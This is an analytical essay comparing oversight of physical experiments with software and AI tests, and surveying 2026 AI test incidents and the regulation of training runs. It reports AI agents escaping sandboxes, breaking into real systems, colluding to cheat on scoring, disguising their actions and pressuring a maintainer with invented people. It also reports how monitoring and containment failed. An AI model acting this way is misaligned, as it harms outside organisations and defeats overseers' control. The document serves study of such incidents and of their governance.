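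No one has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. Some of them had worked towards making one, but changed their minds because immune systems, and the viruses that infect bacteria, recognise their targets largely by shape. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants without provoking an adequate defence, while few natural enemies could attack it in soil or water.

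A population grows if its members divide faster than they die, so even a slow-growing bacterium can spread if almost nothing kills it. Sceptics reply that mirror bacteria would starve, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness. The scientists answered that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could make its own food. Their evidence on immunity comes from mirror molecules rather than whole organisms, so nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would divide faster than they died. Settling the question would require creating the bacteria, which the scientists want to prevent.

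Others would rely on containment, for example by making the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory. The scientists considered this insufficient because accidents could still happen and, once one team had published a method, another could build a version without the dependency. A ban would not stop determined criminals either, but it could keep public laboratories from doing the most difficult work for them.

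Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image proteins at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are still far from feasible, and that fear of them should not halt useful research on mirror molecules. Such molecules could become long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. The 38 scientists also wanted that research to continue. Zhu and the 38 scientists disagree mainly about where it should stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which cells use to build proteins, would make these drugs easier to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell.

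The world would lose much less by not making mirror bacteria than by not testing gene drives, because chemists can already make many mirror molecules without the bacteria, and no cure for a disease depends on them. A ban is also easier to agree on now than after companies have invested in mirror cells.

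## How software experiments differ from dispersed physical hazards

Robert Morris released his self-copying program, now called the Morris worm, on the evening of 2 November 1988. He used a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that the program came from Cornell. By the next morning it had slowed or stopped computers at universities, laboratories and military sites across the United States. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet, is extrapolated from the share of machines infected at MIT.

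Most of the worm's damage came from one badly chosen number. The worm checked whether each computer was already running a copy, but Morris made it install another one time in seven even when the computer reported that it was, in case the report was false. A computer that the worm reached 140 times would end up with about 20 extra copies. A trial on a few isolated machines would probably have revealed the mistake.

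Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out how to stop the worm within about 12 hours, and administrators cleaned most machines within days. Morris had asked a friend to post an anonymous warning with instructions, but the worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late to help. In 1990, a jury convicted Morris of unauthorised access to computers, and the judge fined him about $10,000 and put him on probation. Estimates of the damage ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

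### Two routing experiments and the Menlo Report

On 27 August 2010 RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, ran a test for researchers at Duke University who were designing a more secure way to route traffic. Routers, the machines that direct traffic, send their neighbours announcements of which blocks of addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass these on. An announcement may carry extra information that some routers do not recognise but should forward unchanged. The test was a single announcement carrying a new kind of extra information.

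Romijn reports in *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment* that the announcement lasted from 08:41 to 09:08 UTC. A fault in some Cisco routers corrupted it, and the routers that received the corrupted version cut their connections. As many as 1.4 per cent of the internet's address blocks (almost 4,500) had unstable routes, and another 0.5 per cent became completely unreachable for a time. Most of the unstable routes returned to normal about 20 minutes after the experiment. Cisco published a security advisory the same day.

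RIPE NCC had checked the researchers' software and made sure that the announcement complied with the technical standard. It had not assessed how other people's faulty equipment would react, and it had not warned network operators. RIPE NCC wrote that day that it had stopped the announcement immediately after discovering the problem, but Romijn later wrote that the announcement had ended on schedule, shortly before the problem was discovered. If Romijn is right, the short duration limited the damage, rather than monitoring.

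Many readers of Romijn's account blamed Cisco. In Nextgov's *Researchers knock part of the Internet offline* (2010), Earl Zmijewski, who worked for an internet monitoring company, blamed the experimenters too. He thought academics would be foolhardy to try anything similar on the live internet again. RIPE NCC's *Experimental RIS Announcements* (2010) committed the organisation to announcing such experiments in advance.

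The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted the principles of the Belmont Report to research on computers and networks. It kept the three Belmont principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and added respect for law and public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for results. It also recommended that reviewers consider whether research could harm people, not only whether it had human subjects. That test covers the people who lost their connections in 2010, although nobody collected data about them.

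The Menlo Report advises researchers to identify everyone their work might affect, and to plan how they will limit any harm and inform those who suffer it. But it is guidance, and review boards can ignore it. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota described sending deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, to see whether they would notice. The university's review board had decided that this was not human-subjects research. The maintainers disagreed, and in 2021 they stopped accepting contributions from the university.

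A routing experiment in January 2019 followed much of the Menlo Report's advice and still went wrong. In *BGP Experiment*, Herzberg, Katz-Bassett and colleagues gave operators almost three weeks' notice. They published a schedule of 15-minute announcements, promised to stop if anything went wrong and asked how to make the test safer. They had also tried the announcement on three kinds of routing software.

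The first announcement, on 7 January, made routers running a fourth kind of software, FRR, reset their connections. Cunha (2019), in *BGP Experiment*, told operators the next day that the team had halted the experiment and that FRR's developers had already written a fix. When somebody asked why the researchers had not tested FRR first, another operator challenged him to list all the routing software in use on the internet. DeLong (2019), in *BGP Experiment*, seconded the challenge. Nobody had such a list, so no assessment could have covered all the software in use.

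According to MacSurfer, FRR's developers released the fix on 9 January. The researchers resumed on 23 January, after a debate about whether they should. An Australian operator complained that networks in his region had been disrupted and their operators had not known why, and the team cancelled the experiment permanently. The team had given three weeks' notice on some regions' mailing lists, but the notice had not reached everyone the test could affect.

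### The AI tests of 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by operating a computer. Developers test how well agents can break into computer systems so that they know what safeguards a model needs before release. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and switch off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability. In 2026 several such tests reached real systems:

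| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on outside systems | 11–13 July at Hugging Face | From April | 25–28 July |
| Sponsor understood what had happened | 20 July | 23–24 July | 28 July |
| Sponsor told those affected | 20 July | 27 July | Before publishing its report |
| Sponsor told the public | 21 July | 30 July | Later in 2026 |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

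Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Its main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored, so that the agents could cheat. The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material, so the counts are approximate.

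OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier. OpenAI writes in its technical report that an internal team saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to one of the cybersecurity tests, but they advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI interrupted the tests after an internal server failed in early July, then resumed them on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's staff had to decide under pressure whether what they saw was serious, whereas the scientists in the Gulf of Maine had a pH limit at which the crew was to act.

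Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. OpenAI identified its own role four days later. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that role, and added on 28 July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

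OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The test instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests.

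In the most serious case, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Another model published a malicious software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That view is plausible for a model that believed it was in a simulation, but less so for the one that continued after recognising that its target was real.

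The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert. It later worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted.

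Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from a single run of an OpenAI model, so apparently nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about a fifth, went beyond the test. AISI found no resulting harm, and the agents it tested did not break out of their sandbox. Containment did fail in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests. Anthropic's models used a connection that had been left open by mistake, while OpenAI's agents broke through the controls.

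### Comparing the properties

Rules for physical experiments assume that a regulator can find out where a hazard is, how much of it there is and how it will behave. The table shows how each difference between software and a dispersed substance, such as mineral dust, affects the three parts of a regime:

| Property of software | Notification | Assessment | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies do not dilute with distance | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
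| It can spread within minutes | Weaker once a test has begun | Stronger for short trials | Weaker unless stopping is automatic |
| Outsiders see little, but sponsors can record nearly everything | Weaker | Stronger, with access to the records | Weaker |
| It can run almost anywhere | Weaker | Little changed | Weaker |
| Repeating a test is cheap | Weaker for single runs | Stronger | Weaker for single runs |
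| Programmers can repair faults but cannot recall copies | Stronger for faults | Stronger for faults, weaker for copies | Weaker once copies are out |
| AI agents can act against a test's limits | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |

Software does not weaken as it spreads, the way a cloud of dust does, because every copy works as well as the first. The harm depends on which machines are vulnerable. In 2010 RIPE NCC made its announcement from the Netherlands, but its measuring station in Vienna recorded by far the most disturbance. A sponsor therefore cannot easily tell which countries to notify or how much exposure to expect. A licence cannot rely on a limit in kilograms, but it can restrict which systems a test is able to reach.

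Software can act so quickly that a warning during a test is nearly useless to those affected. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which is not known to have been an experiment, initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had reached most of the roughly 75,000 computers it could infect. No official could respond that quickly, so a licence would have to require an automatic stop. But speed also allows researchers to try a change for 15 minutes and check the results before continuing, as the 2019 team did. By contrast, results from the plankton samples in the Gulf of Maine took months.

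Astronomers in several countries could look for the West Ford needles with their own telescopes, but outsiders can rarely see a test on a company's servers until it reaches them, and at that point it looks like a crime. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents by October 2026. Most had occurred in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later. Voluntary notification cannot work well when the sponsor itself does not know what happened.

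However, the sponsor of a software experiment can have much better records than any field scientist. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found all three incidents within two days. Nobody could search a ship's wake that way a month after a release. Such records make later assessment more reliable, but only for people who have them. Internet routing is an exception because monitoring stations record it publicly. Even so, one of Romijn's readers in Istanbul blamed the 2010 test for a slow connection that it almost certainly had not caused.

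Location matters less for software because a sponsor can move a test to another country's servers in an afternoon. The Harvard balloon researchers spent years looking for a site, and the city of Alameda could stop a cloud experiment because it controlled the dock. AISI, a British government body, ran agents that used American models and acted on an American platform. Under the International Law Commission's articles, Britain would probably be the state of origin, since it controlled the activity. The articles are much less useful when a sponsor hides, as Morris tried to. A platform such as GitHub may be the nearest equivalent to Alameda's council, since it can remove accounts and code, but it can usually monitor only its own site.

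Software experiments are easy to repeat, and repetition turns a tiny risk into a considerable one, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each run has a one in 100,000 chance of reaching a real system, a single run seems safe, but 141,006 independent runs have about a 76 per cent chance of at least one incident. Notifying and licensing each run separately would be impractical, so notices and licences would have to cover a whole series. Runs that share a mistake, however, are not independent. Four of the six runs that Anthropic found used the same scenario, in which an invented company had the same name as a real website.

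Repetition is also software's greatest advantage for assessment. Scientists could not rerun the 1947 hurricane without seeding, but Anthropic could restart a test from a chosen moment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of such replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. This is good evidence that the choice of model mattered, but it doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would attack in new tests, because every replay started from a point in a run that had already gone wrong.

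An agent that fails at its task may try another route. This last difference in the table has no close parallel among physical hazards. Dust does not adapt to get out of its container, and even a gene drive, which spreads without diluting, does not change its method when it meets an obstacle. If the agent may choose its targets, the sponsor cannot name them in advance, which also weakens notification.

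Software agents that can act undermine the usual argument for several barriers, which assumes that the barriers fail independently. An agent can study one barrier after another, and OpenAI's agents told each other what they had found. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 70 per cent, and all the others could then use it. Testing one agent at a time would miss this combined risk.

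Unlike a pollutant in a water sample, a software agent can also interfere with the evidence of what it has done. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised their actions in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. The falsifications were small, but an inspector who relies on such records needs at least one source that the agent cannot alter.

An agent could help to enforce a limit, as Anthropic's third model did when it stopped. That was one run, however, and the model had already compromised a real system. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 continued its attack in later tests after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. A licensing authority should therefore treat a model's good behaviour as an extra protection and require containment that does not depend on it.

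Some of the failures were more ordinary than this comparison suggests. Anthropic and its partner had not checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. AISI had misconfigured some tasks so that they appeared to the agent to be unsolvable within their scope, although agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. An outside reviewer with a checklist could have caught both mistakes. Better testing rules would prevent some incidents even if the agents became no more reliable.

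### Patches, copied weights and chips

The strongest argument for lighter rules is that programmers can repair software everywhere at once. Cisco published its advisory on the day of the 2010 test, and FRR's developers needed about a day to write a fix in 2019. Nobody could have repaired the Earth's radiation belts after Starfish Prime. For software faults, notifying the right people quickly may do more good than a long review beforehand.

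But a fix protects only the machines whose owners install it. The Slammer worm spread through a flaw for which Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier. A hospital or power station may also be unable to restart its computers as soon as a fix is available. And fixing a flaw does not retrieve data that an agent has already copied.

Fast repair is also a reason to tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing the details. In environmental law, openness towards everyone is usually best, but an early public description of a software flaw can help attackers. RIPE NCC declined to publish the modified software from its 2010 test for this reason. On 6 July 2026 OpenAI privately told the maker of an internal tool about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had found. A sensible rule would require the sponsor to tell the maker and anyone already affected at once, and to publish the technical details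 after a fixed period. The public can still learn immediately that an incident has occurred, which is enough for victims to start looking for damage.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them to their own computers. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. In February 2023 the technology company Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. The largest model had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each fill about 130 gigabytes and take about 17 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not reach copies on private computers.

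After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model, which worked because the company still controlled the weights. These steps would have achieved almost nothing if the weights had been public. Releasing weights therefore resembles releasing a self-sustaining gene drive, and a licence is useful only before release. Unlike a gene drive, however, weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses. For a model with modest abilities, the benefits of release may well outweigh the loss of control.

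Very large models need specialised chips to run and many more to train, which is the best objection to the view that software leaves inspectors nothing to measure. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in 2024, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A company can't easily hide a building that uses as much electricity as a town. Officials can count the chips, ask the electricity supplier about the load and inspect the site before the work begins, much as they could with a factory.

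Counting chips is less useful for governing tests of a finished model, because testing takes far less computing than training. Morris needed one computer, and a small company can rent access to a model it could not have trained. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three incidents in October 2026 involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff but reached no private data. An authority that licensed only large computations would probably have reviewed the training of Mythos 5, but not AISI's 43 runs with it.

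## Notification, assessment and licensing of large AI training runs

A training run is the computation that produces or further trains an AI model. It usually starts with pretraining, in which software adjusts the model's weights until it predicts text well. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Training happens inside data centres, so a run resembles a collider experiment more than a release of mineral dust. Some researchers and legislators nevertheless want governments to oversee the run itself, while others would wait until the developer releases or uses the model.

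### Training, internal use and release

Supporters of oversight during training point out that many problems can arise before a model is released. Developers cannot reliably predict what a large model will be able to do until they have trained it, and thieves can steal its weights as soon as they exist. The model may already be operating computers during reinforcement learning. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent training in a supposedly offline environment accessed the web and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A company can also use a new model to help design its successor long before anyone outside the company knows the new model exists.

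People who think the risk comes from release and use reply that the same weights can be harmless or dangerous, depending on who runs them, with what tools and behind which safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A model has no test results before it is trained, so officials who had to approve the run in advance would mostly be judging the developer's forecast. They might refuse models that would have been useful.

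This reply is convincing for pretraining, when the model only predicts text and has no tools, but much weaker for reinforcement learning and internal use. Most of the activity in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered that model.

Oversight can happen at several stages. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, in which the company trains and tests a model, lets employees use it, and then offers it to outsiders. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and a regulator could do the same.

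### Counting the computation

Most laws on large models use a threshold based on computation, because the developer can estimate it before the run begins. The usual approximation is

*C* = 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), *N* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training material. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the weights.

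A model with 280 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but only a sixth of the 10²⁶ in American state laws. The same model would reach the American threshold with about 60 trillion tokens. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, about 40 per cent of their rated speed, 100,000 H100 chips could finish the smaller run in five days and reach 10²⁶ in a month.

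Training compute also depends on the model's design, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and *N* counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 10 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds.

A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful as developers find more efficient methods. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will after two years achieve what once took 9 × 10²⁵, nearly the American threshold. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which is close to that rate. Its range of five to 14 months implies that a tenfold gain would take between about 1.4 and 3.9 years. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but as chips became cheaper it would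 cover more and more ordinary companies.

Pretraining is also only part of the computation that makes a model capable. The EU and California both tell developers to add their own later training to the total. But under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, another company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. In the example above, the second company could add 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning without reaching that threshold.

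Running the finished model, called inference, does not normally count. It takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a million tokens of reasoning about one problem would take the example model about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Working on 30 million such problems would take as much computation as the training run. A model often solves harder problems if it can reason for longer, so its users can increase its abilities without further training.

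Computation is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look, but a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposed thresholds based on perplexity, with developers demonstrating safeguards before they pass each one. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions of text are. A value of 10 is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Unlike a limit on FLOP, this measure would reflect efficiency gains. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so regulators would also need to test directly for dangerous abilities.

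### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. If the training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk that could significantly affect the European market or society as a whole. The Commission can change this threshold, and it can also classify a model below it as posing systemic risk.

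The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well ahead, so they often know before training starts that they will cross it. But they can start training without waiting for the Commission's answer. A developer can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Act does not oblige the Commission to notify governments outside the EU.

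The developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which people try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and the computers that hold them. Developers that follow a voluntary code of practice from 2025 also send the Commission a report on a model's risks before release, so the developer writes the first assessment, as the sponsor of an ocean experiment does.

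These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

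These powers mainly concern models that a company puts on the market. The Act generally exempts earlier research and development, so a company that trained a very large model in Texas purely for its own research would probably have no obligations to the Commission. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the European and Californian rules, likewise mainly covers models deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

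### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the largest models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California and New York have similar rules, which differ from Europe's mainly in the threshold and the penalties:

| | European Union | California | New York |
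|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million |
| Notice of a particular training run | Within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold | None | None |
| Main assessment duty | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
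| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Tam, a lawyer, writes in *United States*, an overview of the new rules, that Illinois will add annual independent audits of developers' compliance starting in 2028. An audit could reveal that a company has ignored its own framework, which readers could not learn from the published version.

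California's law covers internal use better than the European one. It applies to developers once they start a large enough training run, rather than when they release the model. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

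California lets each developer write its own safety framework, so a company with weak rules can comply by following them. The fines are also small. For a company with $50 billion of annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue, whereas the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. The state laws therefore depend more on embarrassment, lawsuits and pressure from customers than on fines.

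### Proposals for licences

None of these laws requires approval before training, and no country appears to have one that does. China comes closest, because companies there must pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public. But those rules, in force since 2023, do not apply to research that a company does not release.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable AI models. By December 2026 Congress had several competing proposals, but none had become law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts, three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes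 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Ban Superintelligence Act is much stricter, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

| Proposal | What the government could control | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release, which would need approval | Commerce Department regulator |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models, which it could block, but without binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department regulator |
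| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal and external deployment, after government tests, and the pace of development | Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use, on narrow grounds | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Work on "advanced" AI, which would need a permit | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Only the Ban Superintelligence Act would clearly require permission to train. But the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources used to develop them, which could include computation. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

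Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model much sooner. If efficiency improved threefold a year, developers would need about a fifth of the computation for the same result at the end of those 18 months. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest from both parties in mandatory safety rules, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

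Critics worry that licences would concentrate power. Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators, while a challenger might have to stop just before it became a serious competitor. Officials could also favour friendly companies. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, the head of the new department would decide what counts as "advanced" and have complete access to companies' data centres, and the worst offenders could spend 20 years in prison. These powers would greatly help anyone who wanted to control the whole industry.

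Supporters reply that a high threshold spares small companies, and that without licensing a few executives make the same decisions alone. Courts and published reasons can also restrain a regulator. Anthropic's draft would restrain a regulator the most. According to Baker Botts, a judge could halt a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and the expected harm exceeded the limits in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

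These conditions protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they would require the government to show that a model was dangerous, often with evidence only the developer held. The draft would also override some state laws, and it comes from a company that would have to obey it. Under a less one-sided rule, the developer would have to present a safety case to a regulator, and either side could appeal to a court. A training licence could then cover a series of runs under fixed limits, so that researchers would not have to apply for each one.

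### Treaties and secret training runs

A national licence could push training abroad or into secret facilities. The least cautious government would then decide for everyone, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Some researchers therefore want a treaty. In November 2025, members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the premature development of superintelligence.

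The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and require monitoring of every cluster with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so clusters too small to be monitored could not easily exceed the limit. The draft would also prohibit some AI research, because better methods would gradually undermine any limit on computation. Enforcing that prohibition would be much harder and more intrusive than counting chips, since a new method can fit in a short document. The drafters accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

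How easily a country could cheat depends on the size of the forbidden run. Ten thousand H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month but would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁶. They would draw about seven megawatts before cooling, no more than some factories, so electricity use alone might not reveal them. A cheater could also spread the work over several sites, though moving data between them would slow the run.

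Inspectors would therefore have to track chips from the factory onward. This is fairly realistic because very few companies can make the most advanced chips, but existing records may not be good enough. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company named Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have counted every chip that Nvidia shipped to the company.

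Even a complete list of chips would not show what they were computing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and its owner would keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would then take a sample of chips and test whether the fingerprints matched the declared runs. If a secret run used a fraction *f* of the chips, a random sample of *s* chips would miss it with probability

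(1 − *f*)ˢ.

If a training run used 1 per cent of the chips, a sample of 300 chips would include at least one from that run 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors would not need to see the model's weights, which would protect commercial secrets.

The calculation assumes that every chip is on the list and that nobody has tampered with it. A hidden data centre would never appear in the sample. No government is known to operate such a system at scale. Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model generates large numbers of answers during training.

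Supporters of an AI treaty can point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground tests lawful because governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. An AI treaty could likewise begin with the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect. But unlike atmospheric nuclear tests, training runs need less computing power each year to achieve the same result, so verification would have to improve at least as fast as efficiency for the treaty to keep working.

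### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

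The documentation would cover three kinds of protection:

- Alignment training, which aims to make the model act as its developers intend. Staff and AI agents would remove tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
- Containment, meaning layers of isolation that keep the model away from outside systems. Teams would attack these layers with partly trained versions of the model to find gaps.
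- Monitoring, which has to detect misbehaviour while the run is under way. Records of what agents did would go into storage that nobody can alter.

According to the journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team would look for flaws in the safety case for a training run and write a dissent report, to which the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims. The leader responsible for the run would be held accountable for the safety case in performance reviews.

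The writer of the dissent report could catch flaws in the safety argument itself, like the second team that Ord and colleagues proposed for physics experiments. The vetoes add less protection than they seem to, because the reviewers would read the same documents and work for the same company, and so would probably share many mistakes. Three reviewers who each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run would all approve it about once in 8,000 times if their mistakes were independent, but more often if they shared them. An outside reviewer with a veto would help more than a fourth executive.

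Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This is an improvement for a process that moves faster than people can meet. But it might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's staff responded to an earlier alert and saw no need to stop the test. A better rule would also pause the run whenever monitoring detected certain events, such as a connection to the open internet, and require a second person's approval to restart it.

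By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The public cannot yet judge how strict these measures are, because a safety case persuades outsiders only if someone they trust has read it.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

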